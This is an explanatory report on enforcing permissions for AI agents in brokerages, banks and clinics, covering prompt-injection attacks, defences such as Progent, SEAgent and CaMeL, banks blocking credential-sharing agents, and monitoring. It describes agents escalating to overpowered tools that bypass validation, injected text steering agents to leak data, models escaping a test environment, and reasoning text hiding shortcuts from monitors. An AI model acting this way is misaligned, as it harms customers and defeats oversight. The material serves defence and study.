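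*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) shows how often attacks can succeed without such a check. The researchers gave agents based on four models 100 ordinary requests, each paired with five injected attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step as it went along, and 79.05% when it planned first. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these aren't rates to expect in daily use.

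Instructions can also be lost during a long task, because the software around the model may replace older parts of the conversation with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which this process kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. They also cite a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software, so the written rule was the only protection.

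Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to enforce permissions. A check next to the model has access to the task and the conversation, but other software may be able to call the function without going through it. A check inside the order system is much harder to bypass, but it may receive only a credential and an order. The brokerage could use both, removing irrelevant tools near the model and having the order system apply the account restriction and the $500 limit to all orders, whatever their source.

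Rules about mouse clicks are a brittle way to control agents that operate a screen. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce. A request to post a comment or submit a form has a recognisable meaning, so a rule can refer to it.

### What common frameworks check

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, which would not include the brokerage's rule. Mellafe Zuvic inspected the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools the agent can use, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it.

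LangChain, for example, finds the function the model named, generally checks the format of the inputs, and runs the function. An account number in the right format therefore passes, regardless of whose account it is. Stripe's toolkit also has a list of permitted actions and a key with restricted scope, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer the model chose. Stripe's own servers may make further checks, which the audit didn't cover. Developers can add an argument check to any of these frameworks, so the finding applies only where they haven't.

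In a demonstration by Mellafe Zuvic, LangChain ran a call that redirected a simulated merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. When ScopeGate was added to check calls before they ran, it refused the same call because the account wasn't on the merchant's verified list. ScopeGate also refused 48 hand-written attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an AI attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test. However, Mellafe Zuvic was testing his own tool, and ten calls are too few to show how often it would block ordinary work.

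The choice of model affects how often a firm would need this protection. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised call in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for the most capable. A firm that handles thousands of routine requests has a financial reason to pick a cheaper model.

### When a model has more power than it needs

A permission list can contain several tools that do the same job, some much more powerful than others. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which ones models choose, using 544 scenarios in eight fields, including business, healthcare and government. Each scenario gives the model a task and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can complete the task. The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection,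 to test whether the model tries again or switches to a tool with higher privileges.

In one scenario, the agent's task is to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, with its usual validation and notifications. A more powerful tool writes directly to the database and bypasses both. In a regulated firm, using that tool could make the right change without creating the record that the firm has to keep.

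Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a powerful tool when it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In healthcare the rates ranged from 1.5% to 64.6%. Errors made models more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

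General safety training did not reliably reduce the use of overpowered tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. Both refused far more of these requests afterwards, but the rate of overpowered tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training that specifically targeted least privilege worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

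In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested a simpler remedy in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. In other runs, they used an instruction to prefer the least privilege, either instead of the labels or alongside them. The pattern is clearest in the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model.

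| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the first figure but barely changed the other two. The model tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. The benchmark's main measure does not count this delayed escalation, so it overstates how effective the labels were. The instruction prevented more of these cases, probably because it explicitly told the model to retry at the same level of privilege.

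The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant response times in the same format, no model improved measurably and two became significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious without any help, using a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it finished just 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors.

Labels also need a trustworthy source. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) examined twelve configurations for connecting models to tools and found that none checked a tool's description before passing it to the model. A malicious server could therefore describe a dangerous tool as harmless. Parkinson and colleagues accordingly present labels as a complement to enforcement. If the brokerage's assistant never needs to write directly to the database, removing the tool that does so is safer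 than relying on the model not to choose it.

### Writing a new rule for each task

A firm can easily remove the tools an assistant doesn't need if it knows in advance what the assistant will do. For open-ended requests, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the permissions for each task and ordinary code to enforce them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules let the agent search only for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model that writes the rules proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, another update restricts posts to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. When the agent tries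 to do this, Progent refuses the call because no rule allows sending email. The agent then posts the summary.

Injected text might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each proposed set of rules with the current one using a solver, a program that can prove whether one logical formula implies another. An update takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the current rules forbid. For any other update, a firm can require a person's approval or set the system to approve or refuse it automatically.

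Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, they automatically granted every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

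The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, although some other models completed slightly fewer. This was partly because the defence checked arguments; a simpler one that only removed whole tools blocked more useful work and let more attacks through. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

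Progent conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that no model should help write the rules, because a model that has seen only the user's request writes the first set. This is safe if the user is honest and the model interprets the request correctly. Neither is certain in a brokerage, where the user may be an impostor. But Progent also accepts fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones. The brokerage could put its account and $500 limits in the fixed rules and let the model narrow access further for each task.

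Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as text that steers the agent towards one of several valid products. When Progent is installed as a relay between the agent and its MCP servers, it also can't check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls don't pass through the relay.

### Rules about where information came from

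Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system whose rules depend on what the agent has read. A firm labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or comes from an unverified source. SEAgent records how information moves between tools and agents during a task. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows a read from an unverified outside source. In the brokerage, an assistant that had just opened a web page could not prepare an order, even one for $400 in the right account.

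SEAgent allows calls that match no rule, whereas Progent refuses them. Allowing by default interferes less with ordinary work, but a missing rule or a wrong label can let through a call that should have been blocked.

SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero and stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. A language model proposed SEAgent's labels and people corrected them, so these results show what the system can do when the labels are right. There is less evidence on attacks between agents, because Ji and colleagues showed that SEAgent blocks the smart-lock attack but had no large benchmark for others like it.

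On API-Bank, a set of 214 legitimate everyday tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. With SEAgent, the share of correct calls on two-tool tasks fell from 79% to 71%, even though none of those tasks were blocked. The share rose slightly on the other tasks.

The 5.13% represents two tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labelled "unverified", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That change would have let both tasks through, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a line planted in an article could then lead the agent to change a patient's record.

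## How a permitted action can still be the wrong one

A permission check can work as designed and still let through an action that harms the customer. Permitted misuse is a wrong or harmful action that the permissions allow. It can come from a model's mistake, a dishonest user or an attacker, and sometimes nobody is obviously at fault. For example, the identity-checking agents that Guda and colleagues deployed had permission to demand the extra verification that an outdated policy required.

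Someone who thinks permissions are enough could argue as follows. A refused call does little harm beyond delay, so only the allowed calls matter, and every allowed call is acceptable if four assumptions hold:

1. The permissions cover only acceptable actions.
2. The caller is who it appears to be.
3. The request reflects what the user wants.
4. Permissions that a firm gives to separate agents stay separate.

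An assistant that only looks up public share prices comes close to meeting all four, unlike one that works on customers' accounts or patients' records.

### The same call for two patients

Suppose a clinic lets an assistant draft renewals of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for patients of the doctor who is logged in. The assistant drafts one renewal for a 60-year-old man whose blood pressure is under control and another for a woman who became pregnant last month. Lisinopril can injure or kill a fetus, but the permission check allows both drafts because the caller, operation, drug and dose are the same.

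The clinic can fix this by adding a condition that refuses the renewal if the patient's record shows a pregnancy. Many cases of permitted misuse can be fixed this way, because once a firm knows about an exception, it can write it into the rule. But if the woman hasn't told the clinic she is pregnant, her record won't show it, and the software will have no information to distinguish her case from the man's.

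A rule can base its decision only on the facts it can check. If those facts are the same in two situations, the rule must give the same answer in both. So if an action is right in one and wrong in the other, any rule limited to those facts will either allow the action where it is wrong or refuse it where it is right. Checking more facts reduces the number of such pairs, but eliminates them only if the software can check everything that bears on the decision.

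Permission rules are unlikely to capture some legal standards. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends a trade to a retail customer needs a reasonable basis for believing that the trade is in that customer's best interest. The broker has to consider the customer's other investments, tax position, need for cash and tolerance for risk, among other things. Software can check that this information has been entered, but deciding whether the trade suits the customer takes judgment, and a permission rule would have to include most of a broker's training to make that decision.

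The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), written with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative, examines how AI affects the resilience of financial firms. In a foreword, the initiative's co-creator Bryan Zhang draws a useful distinction between controlling permitted actions and controlling intended outcomes, and he suggests testing firms on both. The paper is research, not a statement of the regulator's policy.

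In the brokerage example, a control on permitted actions tests whether the assistant may prepare a $400 order in this account. A control on outcomes would test whether the order reduces the customer's risk, as the customer asked. The brokerage could measure risk by the percentage of the account in its largest holding. The customer owns 400 shares of one company at $4 each and little else. Selling 100 of them would cut this holding from nearly 100% of the account to about 75%, so the sale would pass. An order to buy more shares of the same company would fail, although the permission rule allows it.

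But suppose the assistant then prepares a second order that puts the $400 into a small, volatile mining company on the approved list. The largest holding is still about 75% of the account, so this order passes too, and the customer may be no safer than before. An outcome control gives the brokerage another chance to catch a wrong action, but it can also miss one if its measure leaves out something important.

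### Agents that log in as the customer

A login check shows that the caller knows the customer's password. Banks have long treated this as good evidence that the caller is the customer, but in October 2026 several of the largest American banks said publicly that AI agents had made relying on it a problem.

An outside agent can reach a bank account in two ways. The customer can authorise a connector such as Plaid, which passes account data from banks to apps under limited permissions. Or the customer can give the agent a username and password, and the agent signs in to the bank's website as the customer. The bank's software then gives the agent all the customer's permissions, including permission to pay people, even if the customer wanted only a summary of last month's spending.

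The issue became urgent after Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent in. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the bank refuses access when it detects an agent using customers' credentials. On 14 October, Bank of America said that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Citigroup said that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

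The brokerage Charles Schwab took the same position. It was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). On 28 October, Cohen (2026) reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that chief executive Rick Wurster had confirmed the firm was blocking agents that try to log in on clients' behalf.

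### What the banks detected

The fullest account of what banks had found is *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 22 October. It cites unnamed sources who said major banks had detected unauthorised agents operating inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally handed over their logins willingly, which broke most banks' rules but involved no theft. Some agents had contacted the banks' call centres, and others appeared to have acted independently of the customer's instructions.

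That last claim needs caution because Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a customer is directing an agent's activity. A bank that doesn't know what the customer asked for can't easily tell whether the agent exceeded it. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Reuters said it could not immediately verify the Axios report. It also notes that Axios named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as responding to the risk but did not say that each had confirmed an incident.

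Mills's sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, while the bank's spokesperson said that it had not observed rogue agents accessing its platforms. These statements can both be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution, so the reported blocking does not show that rogue agents got in. There is much stronger evidence for the blocks than for rogue access, because executives at several firms described the blocks on the record.

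Banks struggle to tell an AI agent from the customer it acts for because the agent submits the right username and password. If the bank texts a one-time code to the customer's phone, the customer can pass it on. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser may even use the same device and internet address. Everything the login check normally relies on then matches, so the bank has to monitor the session's behavior for clues.

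Some agents therefore probably still get through. JPMorgan's policy applies to agents that it detects, and its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, spoke of blocking only some of the services that let customers share credentials with agents. Schwab's count of blocked attempts doesn't include agents that logged in unnoticed. Mills reports that most banks also allow, or are moving towards allowing, read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not act on them.

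### Who bears the loss

If an agent sends money to the wrong place, the customer may have less protection than the victim of an ordinary theft. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what American consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft is liable for at most $50. The limit is $500 if the customer reports it later, and the customer can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it.

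These limits apply only if the transfer was unauthorised, meaning that someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given.

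Suppose a customer gives an agent a password and asks it to move $500 into savings, and the agent sends $5,000 to a stranger. If the company behind the agent counts as the person who received the password, the bank owes the customer nothing under Regulation E. The customer could try to recover the money from that company if its terms of service allow it. If a burglar had stolen the password and sent the same amount, a customer who reported it promptly would have lost $50.

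The regulation doesn't fit an agent well, because it defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could reach the same result by arguing that the agent is merely the customer's tool, so the customer initiated the transfer. The customer has a better argument if an attacker manipulated the agent through prompt injection, because the customer never gave the attacker a password or any authority. But the text of the regulation doesn't settle the case, since the commentary on fraud concerns someone who obtains the means of access, and this attacker only steers an agent that already has it.

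Regulation E excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities through a registered broker, so a customer whose AI agent sold the wrong shares would have to rely on the brokerage agreement and securities law.

According to EconoTimes, JPMorgan's executives warned that a customer who shares a login with an agent could be liable for things the agent does against the customer's wishes. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Congressman Bill Foster, who asked in June 2026 whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise such systems and who pays for failures.

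### The case for letting agents in

Customers have a good financial reason to want these agents. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an assistant could move spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which Albu summarises. Over a year, $10,000 would earn $10 in the checking account and at least $330 in the others. PYMNTS found that 37% of the heaviest AI users treat it as their main tool for managing money, though consumers also want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase.

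The same figures show that banks have a commercial motive for the blocks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Apollo report estimated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan is also building its own cash-moving service. This is a reason to be sceptical when a bank calls every outside agent a danger. But the bank's motives don't make password sharing any safer, since the customer could still lose the $5,000.

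Agent makers propose that agents identify themselves. Hong reports that Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy, in which a personal agent tells a company that it is acting for a customer and gets the customer's permission. Muse already connects to financial accounts through Plaid to read balances and holdings. A bank that knows it is dealing with an agent can give it a separate credential with narrower permissions and cancel that credential without locking the customer out.

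Several firms have built something close to this. Schwab is testing a connection between traders' own AI models and its systems through the Model Context Protocol. According to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), Schwab handles the login itself and the model can't move clients' funds. The German firm Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Customers can place trades through these assistants but must approve each one, and the assistants can't make payments or withdrawals. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the American brokerage Robinhood gives agents separate accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a kill switch, and leaves the risk with the customer.

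With these designs, banks can again largely assume that the caller is who it appears to be, at least for agents that use them. An agent whose maker finds the limits inconvenient can still ask for the customer's password. So the banks need an official route good enough that customers prefer it, and some way to detect the agents that avoid it.

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that blocks on outside agents were already in place and that several large and mid-sized banks were now also restricting agents they had built themselves. The new restrictions followed the escape of experimental OpenAI models from their test environment into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. The banks were cutting the credentials agents receive, limiting how long agents can run, keeping passwords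 from them and planning how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. The report relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the Hugging Face incident had put banks off adopting the newest models.

### When somebody else writes the request

Even if the customer logs in personally, the model may send the order system a call that the customer doesn't want. A request such as "reduce my risk" leaves many details to the model, which may choose them badly. More dangerously, the model may act on text that somebody else wrote.

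Norm Hardy described this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example came from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translated customers' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to save some optional output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

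Every permission check in this story was correct. The compiler had permissions from both the company and the customer, and when it opened a file it had no way to indicate whose permission it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer who wanted output saved would have to supply a capability for the destination, and no customer had one for the billing file. An assistant follows a similar idea when it calls the order system with the customer's token instead of a service account.

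Limiting the assistant to the customer's permissions protects other customers. It doesn't protect that customer from prompt injection, because the resulting call carries the customer's own token.

A flaw called EchoLeak showed that this could happen in a widely used product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak confidential information from the employee's data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it knew of no customers who had been attacked.

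Copilot's permissions had worked as designed, since it read only what the employee was entitled to read, but they didn't control where the information could go afterwards. Microsoft's repair closed the route Aim had found, but an assistant that reads outsiders' messages and private files in the same session remains exposed to similar attacks.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, the security design from the smart-lock example, is the most developed attempt to fix this. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. Because a model may be fooled by what it reads, they designed the software so that a fooled model can't choose what happens next.

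Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program. The program says to find the notes, extract an address and a document name, fetch the document and send it.
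2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It can't call any tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the firm's rules. If the address in the notes belongs to somebody who isn't allowed to read the document, the software refuses to send it or asks the user.

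The labels matter as much as the fixed program. As in the smart-lock attack, someone who edits the notes can't add a step but can replace Bob's address with another, and only a rule about recipients would stop that.

This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. These figures come from the paper's June 2025 revision; the first version, in March, reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also had to process nearly three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

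Some tasks don't suit the design. If a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email, the planning model can't write the steps in advance, because they are in the email. Progent, which updates permissions during a task, can handle such a request, but this lets outside text influence what the agent may do.

CaMeL's guarantee covers only which tools the agent calls and where labelled data can flow, and only if the firm has written suitable rules. It doesn't stop false information from producing a false answer. If a web page wrongly reports that a company is about to collapse, the assistant may summarise the page faithfully, and the customer may sell in a panic.

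A 2026 follow-up, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the same separation to agents that operate a screen. The planning model writes a complete plan, with branches for what might appear, before the agent looks at anything. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper also describes an attack that adds no instructions to the plan. By changing what appears on the screen, an attacker can push the agent down a branch that the plan allows but the user didn't intend.

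For the brokerage, the separation is probably worth its drawbacks in any task that combines outside text with a customer's account. Unlike a general office assistant, a brokerage assistant does a fairly small set of jobs, so its developers can write most of the plans and rules in advance.

### Two agents and one forged invoice

A company uses two agents to handle its suppliers. Neither has permission to pay a stranger.

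| Agent | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Add a supplier and its bank details from an invoice | Pay anyone |
| Payments agent | Pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 an invoice | Add a supplier or change bank details |

Two AI agents can each stay within their permissions and together pay a fake invoice. Suppose an invoice for $4,800 arrives from a company that doesn't exist. The records agent reads it and adds the company to the supplier list. The payments agent then finds an unpaid invoice from a listed supplier, below the payment limit, and pays it.

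Companies have long split these two jobs between employees, because a dishonest employee then needs an accomplice. The split gives less protection with agents, because it can fail without them conspiring. The payments agent only has to rely on a list that the records agent filled in from a forged document. If the same model runs both agents, a forgery that gets past one may well get past the other.

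One remedy is for the company to list the combined permissions of any agents that can pass information to each other, and consider whether it would give them all to a single agent. Here, that agent could both add a supplier and pay it, which the company would not allow. The company could then require the payments agent to check bank details against a register that the records agent can't change. An employee would update the register only after phoning the supplier on a known number.

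This test takes more work as the number of agents grows. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and a harmful combination may involve three or more agents. The test is also overcautious, since most agents that could combine their permissions in a harmful way never will. If a company refused every risky combination of permissions, its agents could hardly work together.

The same problem arises with information. Investment banks keep the staff who advise on takeovers apart from those who trade shares. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash turned such barriers into a formal rule for computers, under which what a person may read depends on what they have already read. If a bank lets an agent on a takeover write to a notebook that a trading agent reads, information about the takeover can cross the barrier even though neither agent opened a forbidden file. Software can prevent this by labelling the information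 and carrying the label into every summary made from it, much as CaMeL and SEAgent do within a task. But labels accumulate, because a weekly summary that draws on one restricted document becomes restricted too, and somebody has to decide when it is safe to remove the label.

Both remedies require one organisation to know what all the agents may do. The banks that compromised on read-only access don't know this. A bank can let Muse read a customer's balances and be certain that this permission moves no money. But Muse can also send emails, under a permission the customer granted elsewhere. The bank can't see that permission, so it can't rule out that an injected instruction will make Muse email the balances to a stranger.

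## How monitoring picks out unusual use, and what it misses

Even if a bank can't see what else a customer's agent may do, it can watch what happens in its own accounts. Anomaly monitoring can detect patterns that a check on a single call would miss. But it mostly measures how unusual the activity is, and the firm wants to know whether it is wrong.

### Unusual, forbidden and harmful

An action is unusual if it rarely appears in the record that the monitor uses for comparison, forbidden if it breaks a rule that somebody set in advance, and harmful if it leaves someone worse off. All three often coincide, as when a thief empties an account at 3 a.m. with a stolen login. Each can also occur without the other two:

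- **Unusual only:** A customer who has traded twice in ten years asks the assistant to prepare twelve sales in one evening because she is buying a house.
- **Forbidden only:** A hospital's written policy lets its assistant open a patient's record only on the day of an appointment, but the software doesn't enforce the policy. The assistant opens the records every evening so that doctors can prepare for the next day, and no patient is worse off.
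- **Harmful only:** The clinic's assistant from the earlier example drafts the lisinopril renewal for the woman whose pregnancy isn't in her record. The draft looks like hundreds of others that week, and it breaks no rule the clinic has written.

An anomaly monitor would flag the house buyer, and a monitor that checks the written policy would flag the hospital. Neither would flag the lisinopril case, the only one of the three that could injure someone.

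*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes a similar distinction between anomaly detection and policy detection. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a user or computer as suspect, while policy detection flags behaviour that people have defined in advance as undesirable. A firm can run both on the same log.

### From simple limits to a second AI model

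The simplest monitor is a fixed limit on rate or amount. A brokerage might flag its assistant for preparing more than 200 orders a minute across all customers, or for selling more than $1 million of one share in an hour. Someone has to choose these limits. If they are too low, every busy morning triggers an alert, and if they are too high, an attacker can do a lot without triggering one.

A statistical baseline sets the alert threshold from past activity. Suppose the assistant prepares an average of 40 orders a day for one branch, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 8. A common rule flags any day more than three standard deviations above the average, in this case more than 64 orders. The brokerage can keep such a baseline for each customer, each employee or the whole feature. If a web page plants the same instruction to sell in a hundred customers' assistants, each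 account shows one ordinary sale, and the jump is visible only against the baseline for the whole feature.

Axelsson traces this approach to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, who suggested spotting impostors by unusual hours and abnormal frequency, volume and pattern of access. These signs are weaker for agents, which may have good reason to work at 3 a.m. or read a thousand records in a minute.

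Other monitors model the normal order of calls. A brokerage assistant usually reads the customer's holdings, looks up a price and prepares an order. If it reads the holdings, opens a web page and then tries to change the customer's email address, each call might be permitted, but the sequence is unusual. *TraceAegis* (2025) models the steps an agent normally takes and checks whether new activity meets the conditions for those steps. Its test cases include an agent that sorts patients for a clinic.

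*FinHarness* (2026) applies a similar idea to finance agents while they work. Before each call runs, the software checks the agent's permissions, the values in the call and the call's place in the sequence. It adds up the risk over recent steps, then sends the call to a cheaper or a more capable AI model for review. *FinHarness* argues that a finance agent rarely fails because of one bad turn, and that a verdict after the agent has finished comes too late if the call was irreversible.

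Developers also commonly use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A second model can judge things that are hard to count, such as whether a sale fits what the customer asked for. However, it reads the same untrusted text as the first model, so prompt injection can target it too, as Shah and Kathrotia warn. Reasoning text can also mislead. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that penalising a model's written reasoning during training made it mention shortcuts less often, but this did not show that it took fewer of them.

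| Method | Data it needs | Can it stop a call? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A running count or total | Yes, if the software checks the count before it runs the call |
| Statistical baseline | Weeks or months of history for each user or feature | Sometimes, but the pattern often appears only after many calls have run |
| Model of call sequences | Logs of calls in order, with their inputs and results | Yes, if it scores each call in advance, but not if it needs the finished session |
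| Second AI model | The same logs, often with the first model's reasoning text | Yes, if the software waits for a verdict, which adds delay and expense |

Existing logs often lack some of this data. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed records of agents' work through a monitor. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so when a rule depended on earlier events, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. A brokerage needs times to apply a limit of 200 orders a minute, and it needs approvals to distinguish a sale that the customer accepted from one that nobody saw.

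### Why most alerts are false

Most of what an AI feature does is legitimate, so even an accurate monitor can flag far more legitimate calls than wrongful ones. The result depends on the base rate (the share of all calls that are wrongful), the detection rate (the share of wrongful calls that the monitor flags) and the false positive rate (the share of legitimate calls that it flags by mistake):

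```
share of alerts that are real =

              detection rate × base rate
-----------------------------------------------------------------
detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)
```

Suppose an AI feature makes a million calls a day and 10 of them are wrongful. A monitor that catches 90% of the wrongful calls and flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones raises 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes to review, the firm needs 21 analysts working eight-hour days to review them all.

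Catching all 10 wrongful calls would add just one real alert. Reducing the false positive rate makes a much larger difference:

| False positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Axelsson made this point with the example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a monitor that caught every trace would need a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. He doubted that any system could reach a rate that low while catching at least half of the intrusions. He assumed his inputs rather than measuring them, but the arithmetic holds for anything rare. He also expected that if few alerts were real, the person in charge would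 learn to ignore all of them.

Banks face this problem when they check for money laundering. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. In 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, which tell the government about transactions a bank suspects, or about one report for every 25 alerts. At the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of the reports led to one.

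These figures are old and come from a group that wants lighter rules. They also don't give an exact false positive rate, because one report can cover several alerts and a bank may report a transaction that turns out to be innocent. Still, they show that large banks pay people to review millions of alerts that lead to nothing.

A second check can reduce the number of alerts analysts have to review. If it cleared 99% of the 1,000 false alerts from the earlier example and kept 8 of the 9 real ones, analysts would see 18 alerts a day, 8 of them real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag every large, sudden sale as theft, the second will clear few of the house buyers flagged by the first.

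If the monitor blocked calls instead of reporting them, at the same false positive rate of 0.1%, it would stop about 1,000 legitimate calls a day to prevent nine wrongful ones. A brokerage might accept this if a blocked customer only has to confirm the sale again, but a hospital would be less willing to delay urgent prescriptions.

### Tests on agents' action records

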